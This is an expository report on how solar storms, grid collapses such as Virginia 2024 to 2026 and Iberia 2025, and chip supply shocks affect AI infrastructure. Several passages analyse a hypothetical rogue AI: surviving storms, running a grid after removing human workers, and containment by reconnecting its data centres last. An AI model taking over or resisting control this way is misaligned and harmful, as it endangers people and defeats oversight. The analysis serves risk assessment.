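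### How many people would lose power

The most detailed American model comes from Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, which *AGU Advances* published in revised form in 2026. The model estimates the peak electric field at many sites for storms of different rarity, then calculates the voltage along more than 16,000 transmission lines and the resulting current through each substation. Utilities keep the details of their transformers confidential, so the model draws the types and numbers of transformers at random thousands of times. It then assigns each transformer a chance of failure based on its age and current. Finally, it matches people and businesses to their nearest substation and uses economic tables to trace the losses through supply chains.

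The published study finds that a 1-in-250-year storm would cut power to up to five million Americans and more than 135,000 businesses, Eos reports. Direct losses would be about $980 million and total losses $1.81 billion a day. A 1-in-100-year storm would cut power to 3.5 million people and cost $1.22 billion a day.

These figures cover only transformers that overheat. The model leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failures, which caused the blackout of 1989. It also leaves out restoration, so it estimates the cost per day but not how many days the outage would last. In the preprint, Oughton and colleagues therefore called their results a lower bound.

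A test in Virginia suggests that the model overstates the damage to transformers. Verma and colleagues adapted the method to that state and ran it with the actual storm of May 2024 as well as hypothetical ones. For the real storm, the model put 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power, at a cost of $137.8 million a day. That was nearly as bad as its estimate for a 100-year storm, but no outages or losses on that scale occurred.

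The likely cause is the assumed chance of failure. In the Virginia model, a new transformer has an even chance of failing at between 75 and 125 amperes per phase, and an old one at a lower current. (A power line has three phases, so the 200 amperes in the earlier example come to about 67 each.) But 75 amperes is the level at which NERC's standard requires a check for overheating, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a measured point of failure. The national model uses a similar threshold. It also assumes that every site peaks at the same moment, which wouldn't happen in a real storm. So the estimate of five million may be too high for blackouts caused by burnt-out transformers, but too low for blackouts from all causes.

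Rivers and colleagues, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), looked only at outages lasting months or years. They scaled 37 years of magnetic measurements at Fresno, California, to other places using a global map of ground conductivity, then applied the heating formula to the grids of Europe and North America. They count a region as losing long-term power only if more than 33% of its transformers fail, because they assume spares can cover smaller losses. They estimate that even in a storm that comes once in 10,000 years, about 1% of people would lose long-term power (7.4 million in Europe and 4.1 million in North America).

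The 33% cut-off is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from the practice of buying one spare for each set of three single-phase transformers. But most large American transformers handle all three phases in one tank and can't use a single-phase spare. Only about 28% of the American fleet is single-phase, according to the study's table. The cut-off also makes the result very sensitive to small differences, since a region that loses 32% of its transformers counts as fine, while one that loses 34% counts as losing power for months.

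The insurance market Lloyd's published a much grimmer estimate in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013). In its scenario, a storm like that of 1859 would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

| Model | Storm | People without power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Like 1859 | 20 to 40 million in the US | 16 days to 2 years |
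| Rivers and colleagues | Once in 10,000 years | 4.1 million in North America, 7.4 million in Europe | Months to years |
| Oughton and colleagues, as published | Once in 250 years | About 5 million in the US | Not modelled |

Much of the gap comes from the electric fields in the two models. ALLFED's map of a 100-year storm uses a scale of about 0.01 to 1 volt per kilometre. The preprint by Oughton and colleagues has peaks of about 25 volts per kilometre for a storm of the same rarity, probably because detailed surveys pick up small areas of very resistive rock that a coarse global map smooths over. This helps explain how a 10,000-year storm in the ALLFED model can hurt about as many people as a 250-year storm in the preprint.

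The rest of the difference between the estimates comes mostly from assumptions about repair. Lloyd's expected the length of the outage to depend on how many spare transformers were available. It assumed few for its upper figures, while ALLFED assumed plenty. Oughton and colleagues make no assumption about repair, but if their $1.81 billion a day continued for a year, the total would be about $660 billion, close to the bottom of Lloyd's range. The estimates therefore differ less in cost than they seem to, and more in how many people would lose power and for how long.

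On this evidence, the main danger from a storm on the scale of 1859 looks like a blackout of hours or days across a large region. A few million people losing power for months is a serious possibility. The claim that a whole continent could lose power for months is hard to support, and Rivers and colleagues say a complete global outage doesn't seem possible under their assumptions.

### Spares, warning and protection

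According to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025), the United States has about 2,000 extra-high-voltage transformers. In 2014 the US Department of Energy said the wait for a new one was 5 to 16 months, and longer when demand was high. Demand is now very high, partly because of data centres, and IEA figures show new projects waiting years. In Britain, replacing a transformer takes one to two months if there is a spare in the country, and Hapgood and colleagues note that the system operator now holds more spares.

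A shortage of transformers wouldn't necessarily cause a total blackout, because engineers can reroute power around a failed substation and ration the remaining supply so that each district gets a few hours a day. Rivers and colleagues don't allow for this because they assume that grids already run close to their limits, which is true on a hot afternoon but much less so on a mild spring night.

Utilities would have some warning. Forecasters can see an eruption leave the Sun, usually one to three days before the cloud reaches the Earth. They can't tell which way its magnetic field points, and so how bad the storm will be, until the cloud passes monitoring satellites about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is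 likely. The fastest storms would leave less time. A cloud that makes the trip in 18 hours, as one did in 1859, averages about 2,300 kilometres a second, and at that speed it covers the last 1.5 million kilometres in about eleven minutes.

In eleven minutes, operators who already have a plan can cancel maintenance, start extra generators to support the voltage, reduce the power flowing over long lines and disconnect the most exposed ones. A study of New Zealand cited by Verma and colleagues found that such measures could be worth up to 330 times their cost. Utilities can also install devices that block direct current at a transformer's connection to the ground.

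Protecting one transformer can endanger another, however, because the current takes a different path through the network. Verma and colleagues simulated disconnecting a few Virginia substations for six hours to spare their transformers, using nine hypothetical storms and three real ones. Isolating three substations made losses worse in 10 of the 12 storms. Another plan helped in all nine hypothetical storms but did harm in all three real ones. Only isolating a single substation south of Richmond helped every time, but the researchers had used the three real storms to choose that plan.

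Preparation also depends on knowing where the danger is. In *Mapping a magnetic superstorm*, Love, Lucas and colleagues (2022) found that the hazard maps utilities use show much less geographic detail than the fields of the 1989 storm had, and a much smaller gap between the safest and most dangerous places. According to USGS, Love warns that an intense storm could be "far more hazardous" than anything the industry has prepared for.

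### Would the internet survive?

In 2021 the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued in *Solar Superstorms: Planning for an Internet Apocalypse* that a severe storm could cut internet connections between continents for months. Undersea cables carry nearly all of this traffic. The storm wouldn't affect the light in their glass fibres, but long cables need repeaters to boost the signal, and these draw electricity from a copper conductor that runs the length of the cable. If a GIC burnt out the repeaters, ships would have to haul up the cable and replace them.

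The argument depends on how much current a cable would carry, and Hapgood and colleagues think Abdu Jyothi wrongly assumed currents like those in power grids. A cable's thin conductor has a much higher resistance than a power line. In a 6,000-kilometre cable with an illustrative resistance of one ohm per kilometre, even the 3,000 volts that the British experts suggest as a worst case would drive only half an ampere, 1/400 of the current in the earlier power line example. Cable designers also leave a margin in the power supply for this kind of disturbance.

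In a 2022 paper, Castellanos and other engineers at Google then measured the effect by tracking the supply voltage of four ocean cables during periods of solar activity. They found that the voltage changed more when the magnetic disturbance was stronger. They extended this trend to a storm like the one in 1859 and concluded that such a storm would not damage the cables.

Google's engineers have the stronger case, though they extrapolated a long way from moderate storms. Evidence from a very severe storm in February 1958 also supports them. The voltage along a telephone cable between Scotland and Newfoundland reached 2,650 volts, then 2,100 volts in the opposite direction within seven minutes. Hapgood and colleagues still list damaged repeaters as a possible effect of an extreme storm, and they would like to see cable measurements from May 2024. The landing stations on shore also need power,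 so a long blackout could stop an undamaged cable from working once the stations' backup fuel ran out.

### Whether a storm would stop an AI

Many large AI data centres are in areas vulnerable to a solar storm. The highest risks in the national model are around the Great Lakes, in the Upper Midwest, along the Appalachians and in the Northeast. Ohio and Virginia, two of the main states for large AI sites, lie at least partly in these areas. Texas, which has about twice as many sites as either, lies outside them and has its own grid, so a collapse in the East would not spread there in the usual way. Colossus 2 in Memphis is also outside the highest-risk areas.

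Counting by state is crude because the expected field varies 600-fold within Virginia alone. Verma and colleagues found the greatest danger around Richmond, which has both strong fields and many high-voltage lines. To judge a particular data centre's exposure, its owner would need to know the local geology, the direction of the lines and the age of the transformers that feed it.

Even so, a storm seems unlikely to shut down AI as a whole. Five million people are about 1.5% of Americans. If AI data centres were five times as likely as the average household to lose power, roughly 7% of American AI computing would go offline, and computing elsewhere in the world would face different conditions. Hapgood and colleagues note that the most intense currents cover a few hundred kilometres at most. A wide voltage collapse would affect far more sites, but backup generators can easily handle a nine-hour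 blackout like the one in 1989. Only a regional blackout lasting several days would outlast the fuel at most sites, and an AI with copies in Texas or Europe would keep running there.

The servers themselves would probably be fine. A solar storm induces slow currents that need long wires to build up, unlike a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which includes a very fast burst that can damage electronics directly. The Sun can also disturb chips by sending out high-energy particles that set off a shower of neutrons in the atmosphere. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that once in 150 years such an event would raise ground-level radiation in London 200-fold for one to twelve hours. A large cluster that normally had one radiation-induced crash a day would then have one every seven minutes. Training would be impractical during those hours, but engineers could restart it afterward from a saved copy. The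 storm of 1859 does not seem to have come with such an event.

A solar storm is poor protection against a rogue AI because it would probably leave most computers undamaged, and it would hurt people at least as badly as it hurt the AI.

Solar storms are a greater obstacle to an AI that has killed or driven off the people who make transformers. At 3% to 12% per decade, the chance of at least one storm like 1859's in a century is 26% to 72%, and lesser storms would wear out the equipment in between. To keep a continental grid running for that long, the AI would need transformer factories, or a very large stock of spares and machines able to install them. It could also give up long transmission lines. A data centre that runs on its own solar panels and batteries has no 200-kilometre conductor exposed to the storm, so this obstacle applies much less to an AI that doesn't need to operate on a large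 scale.

### What people would lose

For a society that depends on AI, the national model probably counts losses in the wrong places. It assigns each substation the people and businesses nearby, so if a substation that feeds a data centre in Virginia fails, the model counts the loss to its neighbours but not to a hospital in another state that uses the data centre's servers. Oughton and colleagues acknowledge that their economic tables, which date from 2023, may not capture the growing role of AI, so the model may underestimate the losses. It also leaves out backup power at data centres, which would reduce them.

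Losing several large sites for months would probably mean rationing, higher prices or slower service for users elsewhere. They might hardly notice if other sites had room for the extra work, but AI companies tend to run their expensive chips as close to full capacity as they can. A storm would also degrade satellite navigation and some radio links for several days, while utilities were sending crews to unfamiliar places.

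AI data centres may worsen a solar storm's effects on the grid. The commentary *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom* argues that the sudden swings in their power demand during training become much riskier in a severe storm, because saturated transformers would already have lowered the grid's voltage. Nobody seems to have modelled these two effects together. AI companies could cheaply reduce the risk by pausing training runs as soon as a severe storm warning came in.

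The harder decision would come after the storm, if a utility had one spare transformer and two failed substations, one feeding a town and the other a data centre. The data centre's owner could offer far more money than the town. If hospitals and banks in a dozen states relied on the data centre, the owner would also have a reasonable argument for getting the transformer first. Regulators could decide the order of repairs before a storm, when nobody yet knows which substations will fail.

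## Two grid disturbances: Virginia in 2024 and Iberia in 2025

A grid can collapse without a solar storm. On a mild day in April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal failed in less than 90 seconds, mainly because the voltage rose and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Nine months earlier, data centres in Virginia had disconnected for the same reason. This didn't cause a blackout, but it showed one way data centres could contribute to one.

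### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Virginia. An arrester normally protects a line by diverting voltage surges into the ground, but this one created a permanent short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the timing of the events that followed to the millisecond.

Circuit breakers cut off the line almost at once, as they should. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a branch that touches a wire and falls away, so breakers usually reconnect the line automatically in case the fault has cleared. These breakers made three attempts at each end. The arrester was still broken, so every attempt restarted the short circuit, and the area had six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

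About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power; the utility had not disconnected them. How long they stayed on backup power depended on the type of equipment.

In many data centres, a battery UPS takes over during a dip and returns the site to the grid once the voltage recovers. Other sites use a heavy flywheel, whose spin keeps the electricity flowing while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

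Most of the lasting loss came from a control scheme that counts voltage dips. If it counts three within a minute, a typical setting, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours, although the three dips together had lasted only a sixth of a second.

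The rule makes sense for a single site. Repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come, a UPS battery holds only minutes of power, and a technician can check that the supply is steady before switching back. But many neighbouring sites had the same rule and experienced the same dips, which made this a common-cause event. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry for copying its designs from campus to campus. He adds that nobody had coordinated the counting scheme with the utility's practice of reconnecting a faulty line several times.

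The power plants were now producing 1,500 megawatts more than customers were using. The surplus sped up their generators, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz before settling about four minutes later. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because the lines were carrying less power. Operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage.

Neither change was dangerous, but NERC notes that planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of equally large customers. The grid would also suddenly be short of power if a gigawatt of demand came back all at once. Manual reconnection avoids this as long as the data centres' staff agree the timing with the grid operator.

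### Bigger drops and new rules

The same thing happened in February 2025, when about another 1,500 megawatts left the grid in the same utility's territory. A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's load. Operators brought supply and demand back within normal limits in nine minutes.

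The second wave is more worrying than the size of the first, because those data centres were reacting to other data centres. Suppose each wave of disconnections sets off another that is *r* times as large. As long as *r* is below 1, the waves die out, and the total is:

total = first wave × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = first wave ÷ (1 − *r*)

In July 2026 the second wave was about 0.37 times the first, and there was no third. If *r* is above 1, each wave is larger than the last, and the disconnections continue until something else stops them or the grid collapses. This model is only rough because *r* changes from moment to moment, depending on how close the voltage is to the limits of the remaining equipment. These changes also explain why a grid can absorb a shock one day and fail on another.

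Regulators had already begun to act. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at Level 3, its highest level. It was only the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Through an earlier, milder alert, NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risks from data centres.

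The new alert set out seven actions. Among other things, NERC wants grid companies to collect each site's UPS settings, work out which faults could make many sites disconnect from the grid at the same time, install fault recorders, and set up direct communication with data-centre operators. NERC also wants them to test each new site before it goes into service, where possible with its computers running, at 10% above and then 10% below normal voltage.

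The alert is weaker than its rank suggests. The companies had to acknowledge it within a week and answer 33 questions by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). But they face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions. The alert also went to grid companies rather than data centres, whose settings caused the problem but which were not subject to NERC's standards.

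On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. The draft rules covered sites of 50 megawatts or more with high-voltage connections, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent regulators separate proposals in November. PJM doesn't expect the most important requirement, that data centres stay connected through brief dips and surges, until 2027. Texas's own version took effect in August 2026.

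Data centres have a reason to resist staying connected, because it exposes their computers to more of each disturbance, whereas switching to a battery has almost no downside for them. Savalia admits that some existing sites could not comply with their present equipment, but he argues that the industry should retire the counting schemes. His case is strong, because a data centre that destabilises the grid to protect itself may end up needing its generators for much longer.

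The swings in AI sites' power demand can also strain equipment when no fault has occurred. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warned that these swings could physically damage the grid if they matched one of its critical frequencies. The shaft of a large generator, for example, twists slightly under load and has natural frequencies, so small pushes at one of those frequencies can build up into larger twists. A site that makes its own electricity puts its own generators and batteries under the same strain. The paper describes a risk and doesn't report actual damage. AI companies have a strong incentive to fix the problem because they pay for both the equipment that causes the swings and equipment that the swings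 could damage.

### How the Iberian grid collapsed

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe in more than twenty years. It was also the first there to be caused by excessively high voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected countries.

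In a solar storm, transformers use up reactive power and the voltage sags. Spain had the opposite problem, because long lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. Spain relied on power plants to absorb it, and on shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switched on and off by hand.

Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and switching on extra lines. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use.

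At that point large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output:

*Q* = *kP*

Here *P* is the power a plant sends out, *Q* is the reactive power it absorbs and *k* is a constant. For example, if *k* were 0.2, a 500-megawatt drop in output would reduce absorption by 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The plants therefore absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. A plant that responded to voltage would have increased its absorption.

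POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out how the panel reconstructed the following minute and a half.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
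| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line still exporting power to France, disconnects |

Each of the three large losses was bigger than the one before, so *r* in the rough model above was greater than 1. Including smaller plants, Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, only about a tenth of its demand. The rest of the grid then collapsed within seconds. The blackout cut off more than 31 gigawatts of demand in Spain and Portugal, based on the figures in Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

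Some plants disconnected earlier than they needed to. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025). Most of Europe treats anything up to 420 kilovolts as normal. The panel found that many plants' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Spain also let its grid run as high as 435 kilovolts, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that same level, which left little or no safety margin.

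The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. They disconnect customers when frequency falls, which helps when failed power plants leave too little electricity. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, as happened when the data centres in Virginia disconnected, so it is a poor remedy for high voltage.

Wind and solar plants played a large part in the Iberian blackout, but they were following rules that barred them from responding to voltage. Several large conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Many people blamed renewable energy, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the idea that Spain had too much of it, or too little inertia (the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed). The panel's simulations support this, since more inertia would not have kept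 Iberia's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

The panel does not list data centres among the causes. But if a few thousand megawatts of data centres had been running in southern Spain that day with protection settings like those in Virginia, the voltage would have risen even faster when they disconnected. AI could therefore contribute to a blackout even if no AI system does anything wrong, because of where companies put their data centres and how they set the protection.

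### The black start

Restoring power took far longer than losing it, partly because large plants need a lot of outside electricity to restart. A nuclear plant generally needs about 10% of its capacity to run pumps, controls and other essentials before it reconnects, and a combined-cycle gas plant needs 5% to 10%, according to CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025). A 1,000-megawatt reactor would need about 100 megawatts of outside power. A hydroelectric plant needs very little, because falling water turns the turbine once the gates open.

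A black start usually begins with a plant of that sort. Its crew starts a generator, and grid operators connect it to a nearby line and a few customers to form a small electrical island. They add more customers gradually. In Portugal the first steps were only about 5 megawatts each, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. If operators add too much at once, the generator slows down, its protection shuts it off, and the crew has to start again. Once an island is large and steady enough, it can supply a bigger plant or join a neighbouring island. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltage, frequency and timing.

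Spain had the quicker option of drawing power from France and Morocco. Ten minutes after the collapse, a line from France brought power to the substation at Hernani, in the Basque Country, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid. Spanish operators spread the imported electricity inwards while hydroelectric plants started islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, elsewhere.

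Portugal has a land border only with Spain, so it had to restart its grid alone. Its operator used a hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode and a gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) explains that the operator supplied the areas around these plants first and planned to prioritize hospitals, security forces, airports and railways.

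The timeline below also draws on the operators' statements collected by Enlit and on Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | Power from France reaches Hernani |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 17:00 | Parts of ten Spanish regions have power |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain reconnects Portugal to the continental grid |
| 19:37 | Red Eléctrica reports that a fifth of demand is back |
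| 22:00 | 421 of Spain's 680 substations are back, meeting 43% of expected demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's whole transmission grid has power |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95% of demand |

During the restoration, attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. POWER Magazine reports that some black-start plants were hard to start. Solar panels that operators could not control fed power into fragile islands and upset their balance. Telephone systems failed at power plants and local distribution companies, though the national operators' systems kept working.

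The neighbours' help was therefore very important. The rest of Europe still had power because automatic protection had separated it from Iberia within seconds. If France had lost power too, Spain would have depended much more on its own electrical islands, several of which collapsed. Restoring power after a blackout of the whole continent would probably take considerably longer than 16 hours, even if no transformers were damaged, so Iberia's fast recovery is weak evidence of how quickly the continent could recover.

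Skilled workers were just as necessary. In *El 28A evidencia un sistema sostenido por el sobreesfuerzo de sus plantillas*, the Spanish trade union federation CCOO Industria credits much of the recovery to the preparation and experience of technical teams. A union has an obvious reason to say this, but the panel's findings also support it. The panel recommends realistic tests of black-start plants every three years, and joint training for operators, power companies and major users at least as often.

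An AI that took over a country's grid would face the same difficulties. It might do the calculations better than people and could certainly send instructions faster, but someone would still have to find out why a hydroelectric plant would not start, and software cannot control a plant whose communications have failed. If the grid collapsed while most workers were hostile to the AI, it might never restore power. This scenario is more realistic than one in which every grid worker suddenly dies and the power fails within about a day, because ordinary faults cause collapses even when everyone is trying to prevent them.

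A black start would also let people choose who gets power first. REN planned to start with hospitals, and operators trying to contain a rogue AI could reconnect its data centres last. But they would have to know which data centres the AI was using, and those sites could run on their generators in the meantime.

### Telephones, trains and deaths

The blackout quickly disrupted services that relied on electricity. Trains and metros stopped, and the Spanish government said rescuers had helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Traffic lights went dark, and many shops could accept only cash because their card terminals did not work. Mobile phone masts ran on batteries at first, but service deteriorated over the afternoon as the batteries drained.

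At least seven people died in Spain and one in Portugal, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an encyclopaedia article. Three were members of one family in Galicia who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty petrol generator in their home. Another died in a house fire in Madrid. The authorities linked each of these deaths to the blackout individually, so the count could miss people who died because, for example, an ambulance came late. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the economic cost at €1.6 billion, or about 0.1% of the country's annual output. That is about €33 for each person in Spain, which is modest for the loss of most of a working day. Many businesses could do the work later in the week.

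Large data centres in Madrid and Lisbon reported that they had switched to generators and kept running, but many of their customers lost internet access because home routers had no electricity and then the phone masts failed. The internet company Cloudflare found that within about five hours, traffic had fallen by roughly 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal compared with the previous week.

This matters for a society that depends on AI because the data centre may be the last part of an AI service to fail. A doctor in Lisbon who relied on an AI system could have lost access to it during the blackout even if its servers were in Dublin and never lost power. To carry on, she would have needed a working connection, a model small enough to run on a hospital computer, or the ability to do the work herself.

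A rogue AI's servers would have kept running, but it could not have reached most of the people it might have tried to persuade, hire or threaten, because most people's devices were offline.

### When the fuel runs low

In a blackout much longer than Iberia's, data centres would need diesel deliveries, and rough arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore use:

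100,000 kW × 0.25 litres per kWh × 24 hours = 600,000 litres a day

A large road tanker carries about 34,000 litres, so this one site would need around 18 deliveries a day. If all the data centres that left the Virginia grid in July 2026 had stayed on diesel, they would have used about 23 million litres a day, or nearly 700 tanker loads. Their suppliers also serve hospitals, water companies and phone networks.

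The fuel supply needs electricity too. Refineries, pipelines and filling stations use electric pumps, and tanker drivers need working roads and some way to receive orders. CCOO Industria lists fuel supply among the services that the Iberian blackout exposed, along with telecommunications and railways. A data centre with full tanks and a good fuel contract can survive days without the grid, but to last for weeks it would need a working fuel industry. Officials would then have to decide whether AI companies should get diesel that hospitals also needed.

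Those officials and the grid's control rooms would need to talk to one another during such a blackout. The expert panel recommends that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on the public network, which is eight hours longer than the Iberian blackout lasted. A control room that depended on an AI service in another city would need to protect its link to that service in the same way, or keep enough staff who could restart the grid without it.

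## Breaks in the chip supply chain

A data centre on backup power needs diesel every day, but it needs new chips only to expand and to replace those that fail. A break in the chip supply chain therefore stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones working.

The flow of new chips matters a great deal now because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at year's end was less than a year old.

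### From quartz to a finished chip

An AI chip starts as silicon. Manufacturers melt very pure silicon at more than 1,400°C in a bowl called a crucible, slowly pull out a single large crystal and slice it into wafers. Impurities in the crucible would get into the silicon, so crucible makers use extremely pure quartz. Most of this quartz comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

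A chip factory, or fab, then builds billions of transistors on each wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern or add material. Helium cools the wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use it. The other layers need older machines, whose lasers run on a gas that is mostly neon.

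Nvidia, Google and most other designers of AI chips have no fabs, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory chips that are the most expensive part of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, using a process it calls CoWoS. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and Epoch AI's study of chip components with common industry estimates for quartz.

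| Step | Who does it | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Purest quartz | Two companies at Spruce Pine | Roughly 70% to 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all |
| Packaging of leading AI chips | TSMC | Nearly all |

The danger to AI from a break in the supply chain depends on who else is buying, as well as on how concentrated the supply is. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output, but more than 90% of its HBM and CoWoS packaging. If processors ran short, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the rest. They have few other buyers to outbid for HBM or packaging, so a break in the supply of either would reduce the supply of AI chips almost proportionally.

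Packaging capacity can expand quickly. TSMC's rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. Meanwhile, processors have become harder to get. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists TSMC's advanced wafers among the shortages of early 2026.

### Neon, quartz and earthquakes

Four recent shocks hit these steps hard enough to cause alarm, and chip production hardly suffered in any of them.

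| Shock | What stopped | Time to recover | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine, March 2022 | About half the world's chip-grade neon | Months, through other suppliers | None that a major chipmaker reported |
| Earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC's fabs | Three days | Scrapped wafers, a loss of about $90 million |
| Flood at Spruce Pine, September 2024 | Both quartz companies | Two weeks or a little more | None that a major chipmaker reported |
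| Earthquake, January 2025 | TSMC's fabs | Days | Scrapped wafers, a loss of about $160 million |

Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified neon for the lasers used in chipmaking, and both stopped when Russia invaded in 2022. Neon prices had already jumped once, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the chip industry had responded by finding other suppliers, holding larger stocks and adjusting lasers to use less gas. In 2022 Chinese producers replaced much of the lost supply, and SK Hynix began to buy neon from a South Korean steelmaker. The price rose several-fold, but fabs spend so little on neon that this hardly affected the cost of a chip.

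Hurricane Helene dropped about 60 centimetres of rain on Spruce Pine in a few days. It cut off power, roads and the railway but did only minor damage to the quartz plants. Sibelco, the larger of the two companies there, restarted production about two weeks later. Quartz is easy to store because it never goes bad. Sibelco's competitor, The Quartz Corp, kept safety stocks in several parts of the world, and its customers had their own. A year-long stoppage would have been much harder to withstand. Manufacturers can make synthetic quartz, but it is more expensive, and making enough would take time.

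Earthquakes can ruin the wafers being processed in a fab and put its machines out of alignment, because lithography machines have to line up each layer to within a few nanometres. The magnitude 7.4 earthquake of April 2024 was the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years. TSMC said more than 70% of its machines were working within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. Its buildings and EUV machines were undamaged, and the loss was about 0.5% of the quarter's revenue.

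The January 2025 earthquake was much weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more because it struck closer to the large fabs in Tainan. The company still met its revenue forecast for the quarter. Predictions were often more dramatic. TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake*, which analysed the effects of one such quake, warned of "billion-dollar" fallout for data centres.

These recoveries depended on trained technicians to inspect and realign thousands of machines, and on engineers to decide which half-finished wafers they could save. The industry got through the neon and quartz disruptions mainly by using stockpiles and substitutes. But no shock destroyed an advanced fab or interrupted ASML's production for long, so this record is weak evidence about how quickly the industry would recover from either.

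### The helium shortage of 2026

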